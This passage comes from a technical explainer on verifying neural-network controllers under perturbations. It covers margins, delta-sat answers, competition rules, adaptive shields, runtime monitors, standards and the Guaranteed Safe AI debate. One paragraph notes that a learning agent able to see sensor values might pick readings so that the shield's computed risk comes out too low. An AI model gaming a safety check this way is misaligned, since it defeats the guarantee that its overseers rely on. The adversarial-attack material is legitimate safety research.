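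The penalty improved performance under noise on some tasks, but the change in the Lyapunov exponent λ was a poor guide to which ones. The standing walker had by far the largest fall in λ but did no better under noise, while the pole swing-up task improved even though λ rose. Some of this may be chance, since each task had only three training runs. Even so, a Lyapunov exponent seems best suited to choosing which controllers to search more closely for unsafe runs.

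### The nearest failure depends on the norm

In *Adversarial ink*, Beerens and Higham (2023) looked for the smallest change that makes a network misread a handwritten digit. (This is Desmond Higham, not Nicholas, who is cited earlier.) One of their attacks could alter any pixel, and another had to leave blank pixels blank. For images of a 9, the first attack most often produced a 7 (42% of cases) and the second a 4 (63%). A convolutional network was harder to fool than a simpler one when every pixel could change, but on most images it was just as easy to fool when blank pixels had to stay blank. An engineer ranking the two networks by robustness would therefore need to know which kind of error to expect.

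They also checked whether an image's condition number predicts the size of the attack it needs. Across 1,000 images, the correlation was −0.52 when every pixel could change, and −0.33 and −0.34 for two attacks that left the background unchanged. Images with higher condition numbers tended to need smaller attacks, but even the strongest correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

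The same difference appears in the matrices of linear plants. Rump (1997), in *Bounds for the Componentwise Distance to the Nearest Singular Matrix*, considers

[ 2ε  −ε ; −ε  1 ]

for small ε. With ε = 0.001, a change of norm 0.002 is enough to make this matrix singular. But if each entry may change only in proportion to its own size, the entries have to change by about 96%. An engineer who knows every coefficient to within 5% should use the second figure. The smallest change in norm usually alters every entry, including zeros that are there because two quantities have no physical connection.

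The distance in norm is 1/‖A⁻¹‖, but Rohn and Poljak proved that computing the componentwise distance is NP-hard. Rump showed that the reciprocal of a suitable componentwise condition number never exceeds this distance and is within a factor of 2.4·n^1.7 of it, where n is the number of rows. For a matrix with four rows, the factor is about 25.

### Where condition numbers mislead

A condition number is a slope at one point, and the slope may be different where the failure occurs. In the plant x′ = −x + x² + d from the section on certificates, any push d above 0.25 moves the state to the unsafe states at x = 0.6, because the x² term weakens the pull back to zero as the state moves away. The slope at zero gives an estimate of 0.6 for the required push, because the x² term is negligible near zero and a push d moves the state by about d.

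Saturation has the same effect. Suppose network A's actuator can deliver at most 0.35, the action its law commands at the edge of the starting set. Near zero nothing changes and the condition number is still 2, but beyond x = 0.5 the actuator is at its limit. A steady push of 0.25 holds the state at exactly 0.5, and a push of 0.26 drives it out of the safe set on the fourteenth step. The margin against a push has halved, which the loop's behaviour near zero does not show. Junnarkar and colleagues' cart has a similar limit of 20 newtons on its motor. If the network commanded more than about 28.6 newtons, the cart would receive less than 70% of the command, and the disk margin would no longer apply.

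With contact and switching, the slope may be useless for predicting a failure, even just before it happens. A ball dropped onto a table 5 millimetres from the edge bounces, and shifting it by 1 millimetre moves the bounce by 1 millimetre, so the condition number is 1. Shifting it 6 millimetres toward the edge makes it miss the table. The engineer needs to know the distance to the edge, and has to find it by including the contact in the model and searching for runs on both sides. A controller that changes mode at a threshold has to be analysed in the same way.

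### The diagnosis in order

Suppose a solver returns delta-sat for network B's loop. The engineer first checks whether the warning is an artefact of the solver, because this check takes the least effort. It involves rerunning the solver with a smaller δ and, if the warning persists, replaying the candidate run.

The next step is to add up the errors and compare the total with the margin. They all have to be in the same units, here the push they give to the next state. The residual contributes 0.2 for both networks. Each network differs from its law by at most 0.05. Network A's law turns the sensor error of 0.1 into a push of 0.07, and network B's law turns it into 0.03. (This assumes that a precise reference instrument recorded the log and that the controller uses a cheaper sensor.)

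| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Network's deviation from its law | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sensor error, after the controller | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Margin of the law | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Worst case from x = 0.5 | stays within 0.64 | leaves at step 3 |

Network A's state stays within 0.32 × 2 = 0.64. Network B has the smaller total error, but its state can go from 0.5 to 0.73, then 0.937, then 1.123. The model can follow this path with errors no larger than those measured, so no choice of δ could remove the warning.

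A's result holds as long as 0.2 bounds the residual and the actuator is strong enough. If the bound must rise to 0.25 to cover states outside the log, the state still remains within 0.74. At 0.64, in the worst case, the network commands an action of 0.328, so an actuator limited to 0.35 is just strong enough.

The last step is to find which error reductions would restore safety. Eliminating both the sensor error and network B's error in copying its control law would not be enough, because the residual alone takes the state out of the safe set at the fourth step. Better modelling alone would have to cut the residual to 0.02, a tenth of its current size, because the other two errors take up 0.08 of the 0.1 allowed. If part of the residual is wind, better modelling cannot remove that part.

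Changing the controller is far easier. With the law u = −kx, for k up to 1.2, the margin is k − 0.2 and the errors add up to 0.25 + 0.1k. The margin is large enough once k reaches 0.5; network B has k = 0.3 and network A has k = 0.7. This assumes that the new network copies its law equally well and that the residual doesn't grow with the larger actions. A higher gain doesn't always help, because it also magnifies sensor errors. One of the taxiing controllers that Lin and colleagues tested left the runway because it corrected too strongly whenever it misjudged its position.

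The same calculation separates fragility from model error. The best gain for this plant is k = 1.2, which cancels the state completely and gives a margin of 1. The other errors use 0.17 of that margin, so a controller with this gain can tolerate a residual of up to 0.83. No controller of this form could tolerate a residual of 0.9, and the engineer would have to improve the model, add a measurement or change the plant. The measured residual is 0.2, which a better controller could easily tolerate, so the problem is mainly in network B.

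### Whether adding worst cases is too pessimistic

Even if the errors rarely all reach their limits at once and in the same direction, they need to do so for only three steps in this loop. They can add up because they all enter the same equation. Dahleh and colleagues prove more generally that if M has rank 1, as it does when all the errors enter at a single point, μ is exactly the sum of the individual amplifications. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which assumes that the errors partly cancel. For network B this gives √(0.2² + 0.05² + 0.03²) = 0.21, still twice the margin.

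The objection is stronger where the errors have a known structure. The single large residual in the log had four possible explanations, and each gives a different result once the sensor's and the network's errors are included.

| Cause of the residual | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Outside push of 0.2 | stays within 0.64 | leaves at step 3 |
| Sensor error alone | stays within 0.5 | stays within 0.8 |
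| Actuator 25% too weak | stays within 0.5 | leaves at step 13 |
| Plant's factor is 1.42 | stays within 0.5 | leaves at step 4 |

In three of the four cases, network A's state never leaves its starting range. Network B is safe only if the sensor caused the error. B's control law withstood the weak actuator in the single step considered earlier, but the other errors now push the state out of the safe range by the thirteenth step. The less pessimistic figures require evidence about the cause, and a wrong diagnosis would leave the actual perturbation out of the analysis.

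Structure can also prevent double counting. Suppose that the log came from the same sensor as the controller uses, with its error of up to 0.1. A measured residual of 0.2 could then hide a push of 0.42. Adding 0.05 and 0.07 brings network A's total to 0.54, above its margin. But the readings y themselves follow

y⁺ = 0.5y + e + r,

where e is the network's deviation from its law and r is the measured residual. The residual already contains the sensor error. If it stays within 0.2, the readings stay within 0.55 after the first step and the true state within 0.65. Network A is safe after all, and the calculation needed no new data.

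A probabilistic argument is another option, but it requires more assumptions. If the pushes on network B were independent and spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, the state would have a standard deviation of 0.26, and the edge of the safe set would be almost four standard deviations away. But a network deviates from its law by the same amount every time it receives the same state. If that deviation pushes the state outwards by 0.05 throughout one side of the safe set, the average state moves to 0.5 and the edge is less than two standard deviations away, so a long run will almost certainly cross it. Gusts that last for several steps would make an exit even more likely.

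## Reporting the claim and deciding on deployment

Network A's loop can tolerate the errors the engineer measured, but network B's cannot. The label "verified safe except under a bounded perturbation" would still be true of both, because each is safe for perturbations below some bound. Whoever decides on deployment needs the bound, its units and the measured errors side by side.

### A form for the claim

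Suppose the largest residual, 0.20, came from a log of 99 independent runs in which an engineer chose the actions. Suppose also that each network deviates from its law by at most 0.05, and that the engineer has extended this bound to readings up to 1.1, which the sensor error makes possible. All sizes in the form are in the unit of the state.

| Item | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| System checked | Network A's stored weights with the model x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w | Network B's stored weights with the same model |
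| Property and horizon | From any start between −0.5 and 0.5, the state stays between −1 and 1 for unlimited time | Same |
| What is perturbed | The next state, by a push that may change at every step | Same |
| Solver's answer and δ | Unsat for total pushes up to 0.49 (δ = 0.001) | Unsat up to 0.09; delta-sat at the measured total of 0.28 (δ = 0.001), and the replayed run leaves at step 3 |
| Used up by network and sensor | 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.12 | 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 |
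| Proved margin left for model error | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Measured model error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Coverage of that measurement | 99% expected for another run with the engineer in control; unknown with network A in control | Same; unknown with network B in control |
| Arithmetic | Proof in real numbers; network in single precision, with rounding inside the 0.05 | Same |
| Not checked | Sensor errors above 0.1, delays, wear, limits of the actuator | Same |
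| Decision | Supervised trial | Redesign |

The solver stops at 0.49 and 0.09, just short of the true margins of 0.5 and 0.1, where it could return delta-sat.

A typical poor claim for network A would be: "Network A is formally verified under bounded perturbations (δ = 0.001)." Every word of it is defensible, yet a reader might take 0.001 for the tolerated disturbance, which is 370 times larger. The claim also omits the plant model, the safe set and everything the engineer measured. A corrected version would be:

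"On the model x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, network A keeps the state between −1 and 1 indefinitely from any starting state between −0.5 and 0.5, if the sensor error stays within 0.1 and the push w within 0.37 at every step. The solver returned unsat with a tolerance of 0.001. The largest push measured in 99 runs was 0.20, but an engineer chose the actions in those runs. Nobody has yet measured the push with network A in control."

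The corrected claim is longer, but it tells the reader that the log came from a different controller.

### What the competitions require

Two annual competitions shape how researchers report results. VNN-COMP tests tools that verify networks in isolation, and the neural-control category of ARCH-COMP tests tools that verify closed loops.

In VNN-COMP, each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample, and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reported a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. An answer of "unsat", meaning that no violation exists, needs no certificate and stands unless another tool refutes it.

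The latest edition of the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP changed what counts as a valid counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by less than a fixed tolerance. This led to the ambiguity of delta-sat, in which one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with a point that satisfied only the relaxed constraints, and the rules could count both answers as correct.

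The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the submitted input through a fixed version of the software that executes the network and compare the output with the original constraints. Because two programs can round differently, the tool still gets full points if the output violates the constraints by at most 0.0001. The organisers don't use such a result to penalise a tool that answered unsat. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference run also rounds and the result in a borderline case could change with the software version.

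The specification language has changed too. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the first version gave users no way to state whether they meant real or floating-point numbers. In the new version, users declare a numeric type, such as 64-bit floating point, for every input and output. Roy and colleagues also want people to record the versions of the language and of the network's file format for every verification task, since these are sometimes omitted. The numeric types and the versions belong in the arithmetic row of the form.

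Scores can also obscure what kind of guarantee a tool gives. For VNN-COMP 2025, the team behind the tool NNV added a method based on conformal prediction, which scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The scoring rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) have no separate category for such answers.

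ARCH-COMP is closer to this subject because its problems include a plant. Four tools took part in 2026, on 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists each result as verified, falsified or unknown, with its running time.

| Item on the form | VNN-COMP 2026 | ARCH-COMP 2026, neural control |
|---|---|---|
| System | Network alone | Network and plant model in a loop |
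| Perturbation | A set of inputs | A set of starting states, plus a disturbance in one benchmark |
| Answer | Holds, violated or undecided | Verified, falsified or unknown |
| Margin | Not reported | Not reported |
| Measured model error | No plant, so none | Not reported |
| Arithmetic | Fixed software for checking counterexamples | Not listed with the results |
| Repeatability | Organisers install and run every tool | Entrants supply a container and scripts |

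*ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes a container that holds everything a tool needs, so the organisers can run all entries on the same hardware. This makes a result repeatable, but two repeatable results with the same label may still concern different problems.

The only benchmark with a disturbance is a model of a car, which allows an error of up to 0.0001 in the acceleration. The tool JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover an error that changes during the run. Another tool, immrax, models the network's control action as updating continuously, but the benchmark updates it only at intervals. On the single pendulum, immrax reported a violation and the other three tools reported a proof.

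A benchmark on avoiding aircraft collisions shows that a simplification can change the verification result. The specification covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, but tools that cannot handle them all may fix a rule for choosing one. With an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system when the pilot always chose the middle acceleration and falsified it when the pilot always chose the worst. JuliaReach reported only the middle case.

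Some tools proved safety only for a smaller set of starting states. CORA verified the cart and pole after shrinking the starting range of each of four variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. The results table lists the benchmark as verified, with an asterisk. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor safe after six ranges were shrunk a hundredfold, which leaves a trillionth of the volume, and the benchmark was listed as unknown. Listing such a result as unknown is better, because a reader who sees only the table will not overestimate it.

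Sasaki and colleagues note that the specifications are still plain text and suggest a standard format. Such a format could include a field for the disturbance and another for the largest disturbance the tool can prove safe. Checking at several bounds would take more computing time, but the results could show whether a "verified" loop was more like network A's or network B's.

### From the claim to a decision

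The strongest claim is a proof whose margin exceeds the measured error, and it can justify full use in the conditions that the measurements cover. Network A's margin for model error is 0.37 and the largest measured residual is 0.20, but the measurements don't cover runs with network A in control, which is a reason to start with a supervised trial. If another 99 runs with network A in control produce no residual above 0.20, the engineer has the same 99% coverage for those conditions. If the push turns out to grow with wind speed, the operator can set a wind limit that keeps the push below 0.37 and use the machine within that limit.

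A proof without a margin covers only a machine that matches its model exactly, and no machine does. It still rules out mistakes in the control logic that would cause a failure even under ideal conditions. An engineer can often extract a margin from the certificate, as with the four-variable barrier in the section on unlimited time. Until someone does, the proof supports at most a trial in which a person or another controller can take over.

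A delta-sat answer doesn't justify deployment. If the replayed run is unsafe within the measured errors, as it is for network B, the controller needs a redesign. If the replay stays safe, the controller may still be sound, and the engineer should try a smaller δ before redesigning it.

Testing can give a statistical bound without a proof. If 99 independent runs all stay inside the safe set, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of runs would leave it. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take 2,995 runs without an exit. Such a bound may be enough for a parcel-sorting robot, where an exit means a dropped box. For a machine that could injure someone, it supports a supervised trial, or use with a fallback that catches the remaining failures.

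| Claim | Decision it can justify | What must keep holding |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with a margin above the measured error | Full use, or use within stated limits | All errors together stay below the margin |
| Proof with no margin | Supervised trial, and a search for the margin | The machine matches the model exactly |
| Delta-sat, replay unsafe within the measured errors | Redesign | The model reproduces the errors that matter |
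| Delta-sat, replay safe | More analysis, no deployment yet | Nothing; the answer leaves safety open |
| Statistical bound | Use where failures are cheap, otherwise a supervised trial | Future runs resemble the tested ones |

These decisions also depend on how much harm a failure would do, which a solver cannot compute. Even the strongest claim in the table relies partly on statistical evidence. The proof for network A covers every push up to 0.37, but the evidence that pushes stay below 0.37 comes from a log. The margin makes the log stronger evidence of safety, because a push of 0.25 would be larger than any in the log and still be harmless.

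### Monitoring the bound

The perturbation may exceed its bound during deployment, so the system should keep measuring it. A runtime monitor computes the residual at every step, and a fallback controller takes over when the residual is too large.

The monitor detects a push only after the push has acted, so the alarm threshold has to keep the state far enough inside the safe set that the push that triggers the alarm doesn't carry it out. With network A in control, the readings follow y⁺ = 0.5y + e + r, where e is at most 0.05 and r is the measured residual. Suppose the monitor raises the alarm when r exceeds 0.2. Until then no reading exceeds 0.6, the largest possible first reading. The reading that triggers the alarm is therefore at most 0.3 + 0.05 + r, and the true state may be up to 0.1 further out. So the state is still inside the safe set when the alarm is raised if r was at most 0.55.

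With a threshold of 0.3, the first residual above the threshold must be no larger than 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.4 lowers that limit to 0.4, which leaves no room between the two. But a push of 0.2 combined with normal sensor error can produce a measured residual of 0.42. Any threshold that leaves room will therefore cause some false alarms, and the engineer has to weigh them against protection from larger pushes.

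The fallback has to work from wherever the state is at the alarm, which may be the edge of the safe set. The law u = −1.2y, which has the best gain for this plant, would work if the actuator could deliver 1.32. It would then tolerate pushes up to 0.88, with the sensor error included. If the actuator can deliver only 0.35, a state of 1 moves to 0.85 plus the push, and a push of more than 0.15 moves it out of the safe set. A fallback therefore needs its own proof and its own row for the actuator.

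### Shields that learn their bounds

A shield checks every action before the machine carries it out and replaces any it cannot show to be safe. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) begin *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* with a train that must stop before a given point. The train's controller chooses to accelerate or brake at least once every T seconds. The shield permits acceleration only if the train could accelerate for T seconds and then still stop in time.

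For example, a train moving at 20 m/s can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s² and decides once a second. If it accelerates for one second, it covers 20.5 metres and then needs 220.5 metres to stop from 21 m/s. The shield overrides the driver, human or learned, if less than 241 metres remain.

On a downhill track the brakes are less effective, and the shield has no data on the slope ahead. A fixed shield has to allow for the worst slope everywhere. If that slope takes away 0.5 m/s² of braking, the train needs 400 metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 200. An adaptive shield can reduce this estimate by measuring the slope at the train's position. Suppose the slope there takes away at most 0.1 m/s², and this figure can rise by at most 0.0005 m/s² per metre of track. Within the 400 metres of the cautious estimate it can reach at most 0.3 m/s², so the train always has at least 0.7 m/s² of braking and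 stops within 286 metres.

Before deployment, an expert proves the shield safe for every value of the slope bound, so the proof stays the same when the bound changes. The proof uses the differential dynamic logic that Platzer and Qian extended. During operation, a statistical procedure computes a new bound from noisy measurements and replaces the old one only if the new one is tighter.

Each such estimate can be wrong, so the shield has a risk budget. To bound the slope, it averages several readings and adds an allowance for noise. If the noise is Gaussian, an allowance of 5.2 standard deviations of the average leaves a one-in-ten-million chance that the bound is too low, and the shield subtracts that chance from the budget. When the budget runs out, the shield accepts no more statistical estimates but keeps checking actions with the bounds it has. Feng and colleagues prove that a run with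 budget ε stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − ε.

This theorem relies on the shield never using a measurement in two estimates and hiding the measured values from the learning agent. An agent that could see the values might select readings that happened to suggest a gentle slope, which would make the calculated risk too low.

The agent chooses when to spend the budget and how many readings to combine. A large batch averages out more noise but includes readings from further back, where the slope may have been different. In simulation, small batches worked best on tracks with irregular slopes and little noise, while large batches worked best on smooth tracks with a lot of noise. The learned strategy roughly matched the best fixed strategy in both cases.

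The results below are averages from simulation. "Return" is the reward that the agent collected after training.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train, irregular tracks, low noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train, smooth tracks, high noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
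| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

With either shield, no agent crashed during training or afterwards. Unshielded agents still crashed after training in every setting but the second. The adaptive shield recovered much of the reward lost with the fixed one. The clearest example is the robot, which has to find a bridge over a river by lamplight and never learned to cross with a fixed shield. Shielding added at most 15% to training time.

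The absence of crashes is limited evidence of safety on a real track, because the simulated worlds satisfied the shield's assumptions about the slope and the noise by construction. The experiments confirm that the theorem and the software work, but they don't test whether a real track's slope changes as slowly as the engineer assumed. The averaging would also fail if a sensor had a constant bias, because taking more readings doesn't reduce it.

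Designing such a shield also takes skill. The four case studies required 32 proofs. A theorem prover completed 27 automatically or with trivial help, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user could finish each of the other five in under an hour.

### Keeping several models until the data exclude them

An earlier method lets the model's equations change, as well as the numbers in them. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, define a verification-preserving model update as a procedure that takes a model with its safety proof and returns a changed model with a new proof. Engineers apply such updates before deployment to build a set of candidate models, each with its own verified controller.

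Each candidate model also has two monitors. One checks whether the proof permits an action, and the other checks whether the candidate is consistent with what the plant has just done. The machine takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and drops a candidate as soon as an observation contradicts it. If one of the candidates is correct, the machine never drops it, so the machine's actions are always safe under the true model.

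In the running example, suppose one candidate has the factor 1.2 and another has 1.42, each with pushes up to 0.1. At x = 0.9, the first permits actions from −1.98 to −0.18 and the second permits actions from −2.178 to −0.378. The machine may choose only actions that both permit, which range from −1.98 to −0.378. It chooses −0.8, and the next state is 0.48. The first candidate predicts a state between 0.18 and 0.38, so the machine drops it, and the permitted range at x = 0.9 widens to that of the second. One version of the learning algorithm gives priority to actions likely to rule out a candidate.

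With a sensor error of 0.1, the machine could not have dropped either candidate, because sensor error alone could explain this transition. Feng and colleagues present their method as an extension to noisy measurements and continuous ranges of models. Both methods lose their guarantee if the true model is outside the initial set. If the last candidate fails its test, the machine can at least detect that this has happened, and it then needs a fallback that doesn't depend on any of the candidates.

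### Standards and law

The standards and laws below deal with the robustness of learned systems. None sets a numerical bound on perturbations, and only some require the applicant to state one.

Among standards, ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks, comes closest to addressing these claims. Its second part, from 2023, covers formal methods. An engineer who follows it proves properties over a specified domain of inputs, such as stability, which means that the output stays the same when the input changes. The claim therefore has to include a perturbation set. But the standard is about the network, so the perturbation is a change in the network's input, and a network can satisfy the property while the closed loop has no margin against a gust of wind.

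In Issue 02 of its machine learning guidance, published in 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable throughout its operating conditions and robust in adverse ones. Applicants have to describe those conditions, so they in effect state a set, but they choose its bounds themselves. One VNN-COMP benchmark shows what such bounds could look like. Its networks estimate how long an aircraft component will last, and its robustness properties cover changes of 5% to 40% in between 2 and 16 inputs.

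Issue 02 doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the method used to train many learned controllers. EASA (2026) added it in Proposed Issue 03, along with "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The agency accepted comments until 12 August 2026.

Binding rules are further behind. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the part of the EU AI Act that contains Article 15. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover AI that assists or collaborates with humans, and that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 that would apply the framework to each area of aviation.

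The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are working jointly on a process standard for aviation, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. It covers how a developer writes requirements, manages data, and trains and verifies a model. The developer has to supply the perturbation bound as a requirement. The committee limited the first issue to supervised learning completed before deployment. Networks A and B would qualify because they learned to copy a control law, but a controller trained by trial and error would not.

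ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, serves a similar purpose for road vehicles. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by errors or insufficient performance in a vehicle's AI components, and calls for safety requirements and an argument, backed by evidence, that the component meets them. A proved margin compared with a measured error would be good evidence for such an argument, but the document doesn't prescribe that form of evidence.

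Article 15 of the AI Act is the most general. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and make the systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in the environment. One way to do this, according to the article, is through backup or fail-safe plans, which would include a fallback controller. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to specify a perturbation set. Article 13 also requires the instructions to give the level of robustness that the provider tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Reporting the claim in the form above would meet that requirement more usefully than calling the controller "robust".

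The Act leaves aircraft and cars to their own sectoral rules, which have to take its requirements into account. A manufacturer of a flight controller therefore has to follow EASA's rules, however they reflect Article 15, rather than the article itself.

### Whether a proof about a model is worth having

All the proofs so far are about a model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this kind of proof from controllers to powerful AI systems in general, using three components: a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

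They argue that tests cannot cover every situation a capable system will meet, while a proof covers every situation in the model. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the system or its developer. They also accept that a world model will be uncertain. It can represent that uncertainty with probabilities or with a set of possible outcomes, as the model of networks A and B does with its push w.

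Critics reply that the difficulty has only shifted to building an accurate model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs give strong guarantees only about symbols, and that the threats people worry about most involve physical and biological systems too complex to model in enough detail. He adds that even a good model would need data about the present state of the world that nobody can collect. On this view, a proof could do harm by making a guess seem more certain than it is.

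Network B supports part of this criticism. Its proof at 0.09 is correct, and only the log of the real plant revealed the danger.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) defends the programme. Its supporters don't claim certainty about the world, and their guarantees are explicitly relative to a model. Other engineering works the same way. A bridge designer, for example, calculates with a model and adds a margin. Others can inspect an explicit model and show where it is wrong, which is much harder when the assumptions are implicit in a set of tests.

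Adaptive shields are a more practical answer, because they reduce what the designer has to know in advance. The train's shield needs a limit on how fast the slope changes, but not a map of the track. The critics can respond that this limit is an assumption too. Feng and colleagues object similarly to shields that learn the unknown part of the dynamics by Gaussian-process regression, because they consider the regression's assumptions almost impossible to check by experiment. They prefer assumptions that an engineer can state as a plain inequality. The limit on the slope is an assumption of this kind, and a surveyor can check it.

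The bridge comparison works for a plant like the one in the running example because an engineer can compare the plant's model error and margin in the same unit. For an AI system that acts through markets or public opinion, nobody has a list of state variables to log, so nobody can compute a residual. Defenders of the programme would need another measure of the world model's error before the programme's proofs could support a decision as network A's proof does. The proposal is more convincing for narrow uses where engineers already have good models, such as running a power grid, than for systems that act freely in the world.
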